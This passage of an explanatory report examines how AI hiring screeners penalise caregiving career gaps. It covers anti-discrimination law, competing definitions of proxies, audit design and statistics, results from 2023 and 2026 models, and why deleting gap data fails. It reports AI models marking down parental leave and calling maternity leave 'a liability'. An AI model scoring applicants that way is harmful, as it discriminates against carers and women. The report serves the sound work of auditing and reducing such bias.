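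The UK Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), about a bakery that refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The court held that the refusal was not direct discrimination against gay customers, because people of every sexual orientation support gay marriage. A woman who argues that a penalty for childcare breaks is a penalty for her sex faces the same difficulty, because some fathers take such breaks too.

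In EU law, purpose can still matter when a proxy is less closely linked to a protected trait. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not read them. The EU Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents.

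### Places that protect carers or the unemployed

An applicant does not need to argue that a caregiving gap is a proxy if the law protects carers directly. Soparkar notes that a 1999 US bill to ban discrimination against parents nationwide never passed the Senate, although an executive order covered federal employees and New York State protected parents of children under 18.

New York City's human rights law goes further and lists caregiver status alongside race and gender. The city's Commission on Human Rights says it is discrimination, for example, to reject someone in the belief that a person with children will be unreliable. The recruiters in the Flemish surveys, who doubted carers' availability and commitment, would have risked breaking this law.

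A résumé gap may fall outside New York City's definition of a caregiver because the gap is in the past, and the city defines a caregiver as someone who provides "direct and ongoing care" for a child under 18 or for certain people with disabilities. The same list of definitions extends disability to a history of impairment, and uniformed service to "current or prior service", so the drafters knew how to cover the past when they wanted to. The New York City Commission on Human Rights' *FAQs for Caregiver Protections* (2022) uses the looser phrase "direct or ongoing", but a court would presumably follow the statute.

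This matters less for parents, because a woman who left work when her child was born and applies for jobs three years later is still caring for a child under 18. But someone who left to nurse a dying parent is no longer a caregiver after the parent dies. The city also protects people whom an employer wrongly perceives as caregivers, which could help if the employer takes an old gap as a sign of continuing duties.

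The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2161* shows that the bill originally protected care for a family member "whether in the past, present, or future". A committee amendment struck out those words. The law took effect in January 2025 and covers an employee's "actual or perceived provision of personal care to a family member". The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Protections for Family Responsibilities* (2024) confirms that it also covers prospective employees. An employer could use the deletion to argue that the legislature meant to leave out care that has ended, but an applicant could reply that the remaining words contain no time limit.

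The word "perceived" is hard to apply to a model. If a language-model screener's output says that an applicant with an unexplained gap probably has young children, the model has done something close to perceiving her as a carer. A logistic regression that subtracts points for each month out of work makes no inference about why she was away, but it has the same effect on her.

Laws against unemployment discrimination may be more useful to people with a current gap. The New York City Council has barred employers from basing hiring decisions on an applicant's unemployment, which it defines as "not having a job, being available for work, and seeking employment". That definition covers a mother at home who has started applying for jobs, whether or not she explains the gap, but no longer covers her once she returns to work.

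Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *New York City Anti-Discrimination Law Expanded to Protect Unemployed Status* describes exceptions that let an employer consider unemployment for a "substantially job-related reason" and ask how an applicant's last job ended.

European law gives some carers a different route. In *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that an employer may not treat an employee worse because her child is disabled, even if she is not disabled herself. A parent who took a gap to care for a disabled child could rely on this ruling if an employer rejected them because of the child's disability.

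### California and Illinois rules that name proxies

California is unusual in defining "proxy". The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) requires only that a proxy be "closely correlated" with a protected trait. The rules have applied since 1 October 2025 (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, 2025). They cover software that screens résumés "for particular terms or patterns", which would include a search for missing years.

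An earlier draft called a proxy "technically neutral". TechEquity (2024), an advocacy group, welcomed the phrase's removal but warned the Council against the word "correlated", which remains in the final version.

The definition doesn't mention purpose or specify what counts as "closely." In the invented pool, 83% of the people with a gap are women, which an applicant's lawyer would cite as evidence of a close connection. The employer's lawyer would cite the correlation coefficient between having a gap and being a woman. It is only about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, because most women have no gap.

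An applicant who shows that a caregiving gap is a proxy would still have to show discrimination by sex or another protected trait. The regulations bar employers from using proxies to discriminate "on a basis protected by the Act", subject to any defence, and caregiving is not a protected basis in California. The applicant could show either that the protected trait was a substantial motivating factor or that the practice had an adverse impact that the employer could not justify.

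The regulations also restrict questions that "directly or indirectly identify" someone by a protected trait, including questions asked by software. An application form that requires an explanation for every gap will lead some applicants to mention pregnancy or illness, so it may be riskier than one that does not ask.

Illinois law names one proxy, zip codes, but does not define the term "proxy". The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes under this Article". The bill as introduced, *HB3773* (2023), covered zip codes only as a proxy for race. Neither version mentions career gaps.

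The same sentence of the Act more broadly bans employers from using AI if the result is discrimination against employees based on any protected trait. Since the state added family responsibilities to its employment law a year earlier, this ban presumably covers them too. If so, an Illinois applicant could challenge a model's treatment of carers based on its effect, without having to prove intent or argue that the gap is a proxy for sex.

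### Competing definitions of a proxy

Scholars disagree about what turns a correlated feature into a proxy. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, write that no formal account is settled. The narrowest definition follows *Hazen Paper* and requires that somebody chose the feature because of its connection with the trait. It covers an employer who did this deliberately, but not a model that learned the connection without anyone intending it. Under this definition, none of the three women could succeed without evidence of the employer's or developer's intent.

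Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz drop the requirement of intent in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They define a proxy as a neutral feature that is useful for prediction at least partly because it correlates with a protected trait. Whether a caregiving gap meets this definition depends heavily on the training data. In the invented pool, for example, sex made no difference once the gap was known, so the gap was not a proxy for sex.

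If employers had ignored gaps but called back 15% of men and 10% of women, people with gaps would have received callbacks 10.8% of the time and everyone else 12.7%. The difference would arise only because a larger share of the people with gaps are women. A model without data on sex would learn to mark down gaps, so the gap would be a proxy under this definition. It would count as one even though the penalty is only about 2 points, while the 10-point penalty in the original pool would not make it one.

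In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that British and European law on direct discrimination can apply to algorithms even when no one intended to discriminate. As in *James*, the test is whether the criterion is inseparable from the trait. Weerts and the same three scholars later divided the question into two steps in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024). One concerns proxy capacity, the extent to which a trait can be recovered from a given feature, and the other is whether the model actually uses the feature that way. A caregiving gap alone has limited proxy capacity, but a model can combine it with word choice, occupation and other features, which together may identify women far more reliably.

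In Sonna and Grastien's logical version of this idea, a feature is a proxy if, in some context, knowing it lets someone deduce the trait with certainty when the context alone does not. Their example comes from a German credit dataset that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. Any single applicant in that data who wants a car loan must be a man, so a decision based on those two facts applies only to men, even if it makes no explicit use of sex.

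They also prove that wherever such a proxy exists, two models can make identical decisions about every real person while only one of them depends on the protected trait. An audit that looks for the trait among a model's inputs could pass one and fail the other. The definition's weakness is that it accepts any context. Outside that dataset, there are single women who want car loans, and in a small enough set of résumés, almost any detail will happen to identify one sex.

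California's definition is the broadest, since it requires only a close correlation. The three definitions that do without intent give different answers for the three résumés:

| What makes it a proxy for sex | Stated childcare break | Unexplained two-year gap | Little experience for one's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseparable from sex | Only if it was maternity leave | No | No |
| Predicts partly because it reveals sex | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data |
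| Closely correlated with sex | Arguable | Doubtful, since layoffs and illness also leave gaps | Unlikely |

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that making an earlier injustice worse counts against a decision. If women take more caregiving breaks because of unfair expectations at home or unequal pay, penalizing those breaks adds to the harm, even if the gap is not a proxy for sex under any of these definitions. This gives an employer a moral reason to drop the penalty, but it is not a test that a court would apply.

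The woman with little experience for her age has the weakest claim based on sex, but she may have one based on age. Under *Hazen Paper*, an employer can lawfully prefer twelve years of experience to ten. But a model that has access to applicants' ages, or can infer them from graduation dates, may learn to treat ten years as good for a 35-year-old and poor for a 45-year-old. It would then give the older of two applicants with the same experience a lower score. US federal law prohibits age discrimination against workers aged 40 and over, so she could argue that the model marked her down for being 45.

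## Testing a hiring model for the same penalty

An auditor can run a correspondence study on a hiring model much as researchers run one on employers. Most published audits vary the applicant's name and very few vary caregiving gaps, but the procedure is nearly the same for both.

### Choosing résumés and jobs

An audit should use résumés and vacancies like those the employer handles. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used 334 real résumés from a public collection, covering IT, teaching and construction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* paired generated applicant profiles with 6,007 real US job postings. Real résumés contain the irregular detail of actual applications, but generated ones are easier to keep consistent when an auditor changes the dates.

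In the earlier experiment, Veldanda and colleagues gave each real résumé a Black and a White name of each sex, so differences in the applicants' education, experience and skills cancel out. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* criticises the experiment for those differences, but the criticism seems mistaken. A test can use real résumés as long as each one appears in every version.

The sample also needs some applicants near the employer's cutoff, because a gap penalty rarely changes the outcome for very strong or very weak ones.

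Auditors should also check that their test can detect differences that ought to affect the score. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) points out that studies rarely do this. An easy check is to delete a qualification the job requires. If the score does not fall, an unchanged score after adding a gap is weak evidence that the model ignores gaps. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran a similar check on four language models, using 210 résumés with known combinations of required and preferred qualifications. Numerical scores generally reflected the differences better than pass/fail decisions did, so an audit that records only pass/fail decisions may miss a real penalty.

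### Building the versions

Suppose an employer is filling a vacancy in late 2026, and one of the résumés belongs to an applicant with eight years' experience. The auditor could turn it into five work histories:

| Version | Employed | Reason given for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 2018–2026 | No gap to explain |
| Unexplained gap | 2016–2024 | None |
| Layoff | 2016–2024 | Employer cut the job |
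| Childcare | 2016–2024 | Caring for a young child |
| Eldercare | 2016–2024 | Caring for a parent |

Each history gets a man's name and a woman's name, which makes ten résumés.

All five applicants have eight years' experience, but the four with gaps started work two years earlier and will look about two years older. A model that reacts to age could therefore appear to penalize gaps. One remedy is to add a sixth applicant who worked continuously from 2016 to 2026 and so matches those four on age but has ten years' experience. A penalty measured against this applicant includes the effect of the two-year difference in experience, so the auditor should report it alongside the penalty measured against the original applicant without a gap.

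The stated reason for a gap can also distort the result. Veldanda and colleagues compared résumés with and without a sentence saying that the applicant had spent the past two years on parental leave with two children. They also studied a small open model, Alpaca, using a technique that identifies the words a model becomes more likely to write when the sentence is present. When asked to complete an explanation of why the résumé was unsuitable, Alpaca sometimes wrote that information about maternity leave was "not relevant to the job and could be seen as a liability". Part of the measured penalty may therefore be a reaction to family details on a résumé rather than to time out of work. Adding an equally personal but harmless sentence to the no-gap version would help separate the two effects.

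Testing a version of the résumé with no name is also useful. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a model that scored one underqualified résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Comparing only the versions with men's and women's names could have missed this difference.

### Order effects and forced choices

Some screeners score one résumé at a time, while others compare two résumés or rank a list. Comparisons can make a penalty appear where none exists. Roy and colleagues found that changing the order of two résumés significantly affected which one a model selected.

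Suppose a model picks the first résumé 70% of the time when two are equally good. If the auditor always puts the no-gap version first, that version wins 70 out of 100 comparisons, and the audit shows a large penalty for gaps even though the model ignores them.

Randomising the order removes this error on average. Running every pair in both orders is better, because both versions then benefit equally from coming first. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used this design for 3,920 comparisons per model. If each résumé wins once, the auditor should record a tie. Ties can be common. Roy and colleagues cite an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and order preferences were comparable in size to the demographic effects being studied.

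Forced choices also exaggerate small differences. Castleman and colleagues found that models do not reliably abstain when ranking equally qualified candidates. Suppose a model scores every applicant 85 without a gap and 84 with one. In a forced choice, the model picks the no-gap version every time, which looks like an overwhelming penalty. But an employer that interviews everyone scoring above 60 would invite both.

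The same one-point difference would matter a great deal to an employer that uses the model to choose between nearly equal candidates. An audit should therefore request the same kind of output as the employer does. It should also use the employer's prompt, because realistic details in a prompt can introduce bias that doesn't appear with a bare test prompt.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

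A language model can give the same résumé different scores on different runs. Repeating the test, as Frermann and colleagues did with ChatGPT, averages out this variation. It doesn't replace testing more résumés, because thirty ratings of one résumé produce a precise estimate for that résumé but very little information about others.

Auditors can also make a model's answers more consistent by setting its temperature, which controls how random they are, to zero. The answers may still depend on the exact wording of the prompt, so auditors can check by repeating the test with slightly different wordings.

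To analyse scores, the auditor subtracts the gap version's score from the no-gap version's score for each résumé and averages the differences. For selection decisions, only the pairs with different outcomes affect the result:

penalty = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Here *b* is the number of pairs in which the model selects only the no-gap version, *c* is the number in which it selects only the version with the gap, and *n* is the total number of pairs.

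The same formula works for names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, made different decisions in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs that differed only in the applicant's name. It selected only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in selection rates is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43.

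Pairing greatly reduces the sample an audit needs. If a model's decisions differed in 5.8% of pairs, as in this example, an audit would need about 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. An experiment on employers would need about 8,800 applications per group for the same chance.

To find out whether a gap hurts mothers more than fathers, the auditor subtracts the men's penalty from the women's. This difference is less precise than either penalty alone, so the comparison needs roughly twice as many pairs for each sex.

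An audit that tests several models, jobs and kinds of career gap makes many comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty will look significant by chance even if no penalty exists. When *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied a stricter threshold to allow for its fourteen models, two of the racial gaps were no longer statistically significant. Auditors should choose the main comparison before they see the results.

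### Parental leave in 2023 models

Tests of 2023 models are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have replaced those models several times. In Frermann and colleagues' test, ChatGPT penalised both mothers and fathers for parental leave. The published account does not mention a version in which the gap came from a layoff. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT was reacting to childcare or to any time out of work.

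Veldanda and colleagues asked models whether each résumé was appropriate for a given job category, such as IT. The correct answers were known because the résumés were already sorted by occupation, and parental leave does not change anyone's occupation. Maternity leave changed Claude 2's rate of identifying suitable résumés by 17 percentage points in IT and 13 in teaching. The 6-point difference in construction was not statistically significant. Llama 2's smaller version showed differences of 5 to 6 points in teaching and construction, and its larger version showed no significant differences.

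Google's Bard showed no significant maternity effect in those three categories, but when the researchers tested all 24 categories in the collection, they found a difference of about 5 points for human resources jobs. GPT-3.5 showed a significant maternity effect only on résumés that did not belong in the category, so an audit limited to suitable applicants would have missed it.

The effect also depended on how the researchers arranged the task. When they had a model summarise each résumé and then classify the summary, the maternity effect was no longer significant for Claude, GPT-3.5 or Bard. GPT-3.5 kept the employment gap in 23% to 65% of its summaries, depending on the job and the applicant's name, so omitting the gap does not fully explain the change. Veldanda and colleagues suggest that a shorter text helps a model pick out relevant information. An employer that uses summaries would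 need to audit both steps together.

Deciding whether someone belongs in IT is still much easier than choosing whom to interview. A model could recognise every applicant's occupation correctly and still rank those with gaps last.

### A field experiment on semi-automated hiring

Njoto, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi‐Automated Hiring Systems*, tested hiring processes that combine software with human recruiters by sending CVs to 211 US job advertisements in male-dominated, female-dominated and gender-balanced occupations. Fathers with extended parental leave fared worst, followed by mothers with extended leave, and both did worse than applicants who had worked without a break.

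This is closer to what applicants experience than a laboratory test of a language model. However, when a CV gets no reply, it is unclear whether software or a recruiter rejected it, so the experiment cannot show how much of the penalty came from the software.

Even if all 211 employers had received every version, the sample would also have been too small to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points between fathers and mothers. Fathers ranked below mothers, as they did for the German automotive jobs, but in Weisshaar's American results the two penalties were about equal.

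### Family-care gaps in 2026 models

Audits of newer models have mostly tested the effect of applicants' names, but *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested career gaps in three small commercial models released in 2026. Each hiring committee consisted of several copies of one model, with roles such as recruiter and hiring manager. The committees assessed versions of real CVs with no gap, a 14-month break for family care, a 12-month gap after a layoff, or a 12-month gap for health reasons.

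The average change in score compared with no gap, on a ten-point scale, was small:

| Model and job | Family care | Layoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, HR manager | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Java developer | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, HR manager | +0.13 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Java developer | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, HR manager | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, Java developer | 0.00 | −0.08 |

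In every row, applicants who had taken a break for family care scored higher than those who had been laid off, even though their break was two months longer. Flemish recruiters also preferred the caregivers, while the American employers in Weisshaar's experiment preferred the laid-off applicants.

Zhao and colleagues report no statistically significant effect of career gaps on hiring when they pool the jobs, but pooling can hide opposing effects. A family-care gap lowered GPT-5.4-mini's hiring rate for Java developers by 3.6 percentage points and raised Qwen's rate for HR managers by 5.1 points. Chance would not easily produce differences this large in groups of about 1,500 applicants.

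All of these effects are much smaller than the two-thirds cut in callbacks that Weisshaar found, but the committees were also far less selective than her employers. In a later part of the research, the unmodified system hired 92.5% of applicants, so most could have scored slightly lower and still been hired. If an employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, a small difference in scores could lead to a larger difference in callbacks.

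The models' written assessments appear much more biased than their decisions. GPT-5.4-mini's private assessments triggered a bias detector for 94% of applicants with gaps and 32% of those without. But the detector searches for keywords, including words for career gaps, which a committee member is likely to use after reading a note about a career break. Roy and colleagues also found that models' decisions often didn't match the reasons they gave. The assessments are therefore weak evidence of a penalty, although a written remark that treats family care as a risk could still help an applicant in a lawsuit.

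The comparison also does not separate childcare from eldercare. Its gap results combine men and women, so they cannot show whether a gap hurts mothers more than fathers. The models tested are smaller than the strongest ones available, which could behave differently.

### Stated opinions about employment gaps

Language models give considerably more favourable answers about employment gaps when asked for their opinion. *BiasLab* tested ten models on the claim that people with employment gaps perform equally well, and all ten leaned towards agreeing. It also tested the opposite claim and combined the answers on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour applicants with gaps. Scores ranged from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2.

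The combined scores hide a difference in how DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM responded to two claims. Their responses were neutral or slightly negative on the claim that people with gaps perform equally well, but clearly rejected the claim that people with gaps perform worse. This looks more like avoiding negative statements about a group of applicants than a settled view of their performance.

Giving an opinion is also a different task from screening. The statement includes no vacancy, résumé or competing applicant, so the model can agree without making a trade-off. When screening, the model has to weigh the gap along with dozens of other details, and it can lower a score without stating a general view about gaps. Developers also train models extensively on how to answer sensitive questions, and that training may not carry over to scoring.

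Results on age suggest that models' stated views and their hiring decisions can point in opposite directions. Nine of the ten models in *BiasLab* leaned towards saying that organisations benefit more from hiring older workers. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found in its hiring experiments that the training developers apply after a model's initial training shifted decisions against applicants over 40. The two projects used different models, so their results are not directly comparable.

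### What tests of names suggest about gaps

Names are the most tested feature, and the results have changed a lot since 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested fourteen models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White-sounding names. Of the other thirteen, all released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex bias favoured women.

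Veldanda and colleagues found no significant sex effect in GPT-3.5, but they used only a few hundred résumés and could easily have missed a 2-point effect.

The cause seems to be post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In ten models the researchers could compare before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled.

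Other name audits have produced conflicting results. Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in their four models. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests, but it covers retrieval models, which search for the résumés that best match a job description.

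A model that does well on tests of names may therefore still do badly on caregiving gaps. Post-training can help some groups while hurting disabled people, which Wang and colleagues link to the training material. In the safety data for the open model Olmo 3, texts advocating equal treatment were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. They did not count texts about carers, but if those are also rare, post-training may do little to protect carers.

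Post-training also made the models three to six times more responsive to qualifications. That is mostly desirable, but a model that treats continuous employment as a qualification could then penalise gaps more heavily. When a profile contained no work experience, post-training introduced an extra penalty for women of about 6%. This finding does not apply directly to a returning mother, who usually has some experience, but it suggests that models may favour women's names less when a résumé is weaker.

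GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant preference by race or sex when *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested it with names, but it was less likely to hire Java developers with a family-care gap in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

An audit that compares the sexes can miss a gap penalty if the model also favors women. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, a model that raised every woman's chance of a callback by 1.6 percentage points would call back women and men at the same rate but still penalize gaps by 10 points.

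Even the results of a direct test of gaps apply only to the conditions tested. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that gender, race and socioeconomic status affected several models' internal representations of a person's competence even when the models' answers showed no disparity. Altering those representations changed the models' behaviour in a hiring task. If caregiving gaps affect the representations in a similar way, a model that passes with one prompt could fail with another, so an employer should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

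## Removing the gap from the data

The simplest way to stop a hiring model from penalising caregiving gaps is to delete them from its data. This is fairness through unawareness, applied to gaps instead of a protected trait.

Removing the gap from the data often fails when the model learns from employers' past decisions. People who had gaps still have low callback rates in the records, so the fitting procedure puts negative weights on whatever else those people have in common. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The hiring model recovers the deleted gap and its penalty from the remaining features.

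### How much of the penalty survives

Let *G* be 1 for an applicant with a gap and 0 for anyone else, and let *X* stand for all the other features. Suppose that a gap lowers anyone's chance of a callback by the same amount, β. If *f*(*X*) is the chance for an applicant without a gap, then:

chance of a callback = *f*(*X*) − β × *G*

A model that cannot see *G* cannot subtract β from the right people. Its most accurate prediction subtracts β multiplied by the share of applicants with the same features who have a gap, written E[*G* | *X*]:

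prediction = *f*(*X*) − β × E[*G* | *X*]

Insurers face the same problem when they leave a sensitive trait out of their pricing. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) calls the resulting price the "unawareness price" and notes that it still depends implicitly on how the trait is distributed among people with the same features.

The average penalty that survives is β times a difference: the average of E[*G* | *X*] among people with gaps, minus its average among people without them. For any quantity, the difference between those two group averages equals its covariance with *G* divided by the variance of *G*. The covariance of E[*G* | *X*] with *G* is simply the variance of E[*G* | *X*], because whatever *X* fails to predict about gaps is uncorrelated with the prediction. So:

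surviving share of the penalty = Var(E[*G* | *X*]) / Var(*G*)

This ratio, called R², is the share of the variation in gaps that the other features explain. Deletion works perfectly when R² is 0, because the other features reveal nothing about gaps, and achieves nothing when R² is 1, because they identify every gap.

### The applicant pool after deletion

In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 120 have gaps, and employers called back 5% of them and 15% of everyone else. Suppose a developer deletes the gap from the data but leaves one other signal, that the applicant has fewer years of experience than years since graduation. The signal appears in 90% of applicants with a gap. It also appears in 10% of the others, perhaps because they studied further or left jobs abroad off their résumés.

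That makes 196 applicants with the signal, 108 of whom (55%) have a gap. Of the 804 without the signal, 12 (1.5%) have a gap. The model therefore predicts a callback rate of 15 − 0.55 × 10, or 9.5%, for applicants with the signal, and 14.9% for the rest.

| Applicants | Number | Employers' callback rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, signal | 108 | 5% | 9.5% |
| Gap, no signal | 12 | 5% | 14.9% |
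| No gap, signal | 88 | 15% | 9.5% |
| No gap, no signal | 792 | 15% | 14.9% |

The average prediction is 10.0% for people with gaps and 14.3% for people without. Deleting the gap cuts the penalty from 10 points to 4.3, so 43% of it remains. The formula also gives 0.0453 ÷ 0.1056 = 0.43.

Deletion also hurts the 88 people who show the signal but never had a gap. They drop from 15% to 9.5%, although no employer in the pool held anything against them.

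The formula describes average scores, and an employer that ranks applicants can end up with a much larger penalty. If it invites the 138 highest scorers and breaks ties at random, all 138 come from the 804 applicants without the signal. The callback rate is then about 1.7% for people with gaps and 15.4% for everyone else, a penalty of 13.7 points, which is larger than the one employers originally imposed. A model that could see the gap would invite nobody with one. Real applicants differ in many other ways, so their ranking would depend less on the signal.

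### Why more signals make it worse

A real résumé contains many clues to a gap. Suppose the pool has several signals, each appearing in 90% of applicants with a gap and 10% of the others, and each independent of the rest once the gap is known:

| Signals left in the data | Share of penalty surviving | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 73% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 84% | 8.4 |
| 4 | 92% | 9.2 |

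With one signal, a little over half of the people who show it have a gap. With two, 92% of the people who show both have a gap, so the model can apply the penalty much more accurately. Adding a feature can never lower the surviving share for the best possible model, since that model could give the feature no weight. But signals on real résumés overlap, so each new one usually adds less than it does in this table.

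Sometimes a single calculation reveals a gap even when a CV omits job dates. If an applicant graduated in 2012, lists jobs lasting five, four and two years, and applies in 2026, three years are missing. Replacing dates with the number of years in each job, as in the British CV experiment, hides the gap from a model only if the graduation year is also removed.

Sex also signals a gap, since gaps are five times as common among the women in the pool. If the model can use sex as well as the experience signal, the surviving share rises from 43% to 50%, and the predicted callback rate for applicants with the signal is 8.1% for women and 12.3% for men. A model that included the gap gave sex no weight, so deleting the gap turned part of the penalty for time out of work into a penalty for being a woman.

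A developer might respond by also deleting every signal that correlates with gaps. That would remove the penalty, but also much of what an employer wants to know, most obviously the applicant's experience. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) similarly argue that excluding every input correlated with race is unlikely to work in criminal justice, because nearly all inputs are.

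Deleting only some of the signals can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) includes an artificial example in which two features together stood in for a protected trait. Deleting one and retraining the model raised the measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%. Those features also affected the outcome directly, and the model was too simple to capture their effects, so the formula above does not apply to this example. It may well not apply to real hiring models either.

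### What happened when researchers deleted a trait

Experiments on other kinds of data show that deleting a feature has unpredictable effects. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that removing gender from the standard income dataset barely changed the models' accuracy or disparate impact. That fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that the dataset's other features predict a person's sex very accurately.

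*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested removing a sensitive attribute in four policy problems. Fairness improved somewhat in two, education crowdfunding and student outcomes, but disparities remained in both. Removal made no difference in a housing safety problem. In a mental health problem involving jail inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

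None of these problems involves hiring or career gaps. They mainly show that an employer has to measure the effect of deletion on its own data, because even the direction of the effect can vary.

### What anonymised résumés still reveal

Three experiments from 2026 tested whether language models or simple classifiers can recover sex or ethnicity from résumés without names, but none tested caregiving gaps.

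*Small Changes, Big Impact* started with 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore. It added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, which produced 4,000 variants with identical qualifications. It then tested whether language models could identify each applicant's ethnicity and gender, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 on ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 on gender.

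For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, they also added the clues one type at a time:

| Clues on the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.980 |

The pattern resembles the one in the invented pool, where several imperfect signals combined into a reliable one. The figures probably overstate what a model could recover from ordinary résumés, because the researchers chose stereotypical clues, such as baking for women and building computers for men. Volunteers who saw all the clues did about as well as the models.

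Ethnicity was even easier to infer, and a list of languages was enough. An employer could delete that list, so Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested what clues would remain without it. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. Every version listed English as the only language. The versions differed only in a closing section on community involvement, activities and interests, which pointed to one of five backgrounds explicitly, moderately or subtly.

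Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were right every time when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. A test that uses only explicit clues would therefore make all nine models look equally good at recovering the trait.

A résumé can reveal an applicant's sex even when the applicant has supplied no information about it beyond a name. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 real, anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and had them write a résumé for each profile under 40 different names, producing 1,200 résumés per model. They then removed the names, converted gendered German job titles to neutral forms, and trained a logistic regression to predict from word frequencies whether the name had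 been a man's or a woman's.

The classifier identified gender correctly for 82.5% of résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, compared with 50% for guessing. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. They used alternatives such as *Profi* more often for men. The classifier was close to chance at identifying ethnicity, which was based on German and Turkish names.

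This result is worrying for a developer who relies on redaction, because nobody would think to delete *Fachkraft*. The classifier was also a simple model of the kind an employer might fit to its callback records. The researchers suggest that applicants should leave their names out of the prompt when they use a language model to write a résumé.

Redaction software also misses some of the details it is supposed to remove. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool that ranks CVs for academic hiring committees in the Netherlands. On 300 synthetic CVs, the tool removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers and 92.3% of surnames. It missed some surnames because a middle initial stopped it from recognising the name. Fixing that raised surname removal to 96.6%. A caregiving gap is presumably harder to redact than a surname, since it may appear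 as a sentence in a cover letter or only as a space between two dates.

The same audit shows how one clue can replace another. In the first set of CVs, stronger candidates had longer CVs, so sorting by length alone put all the best candidates at the top. The team then generated a new set of similar length and found that counting mentions of prestigious publication venues separated strong from weak candidates almost perfectly. "Controlling one proxy promotes the next," they write. These proxies were for candidates' quality, not a protected trait, but a developer who deletes signals of a gap one by one could likewise find that another signal still reveals it.

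### Recovering a trait and acting on it

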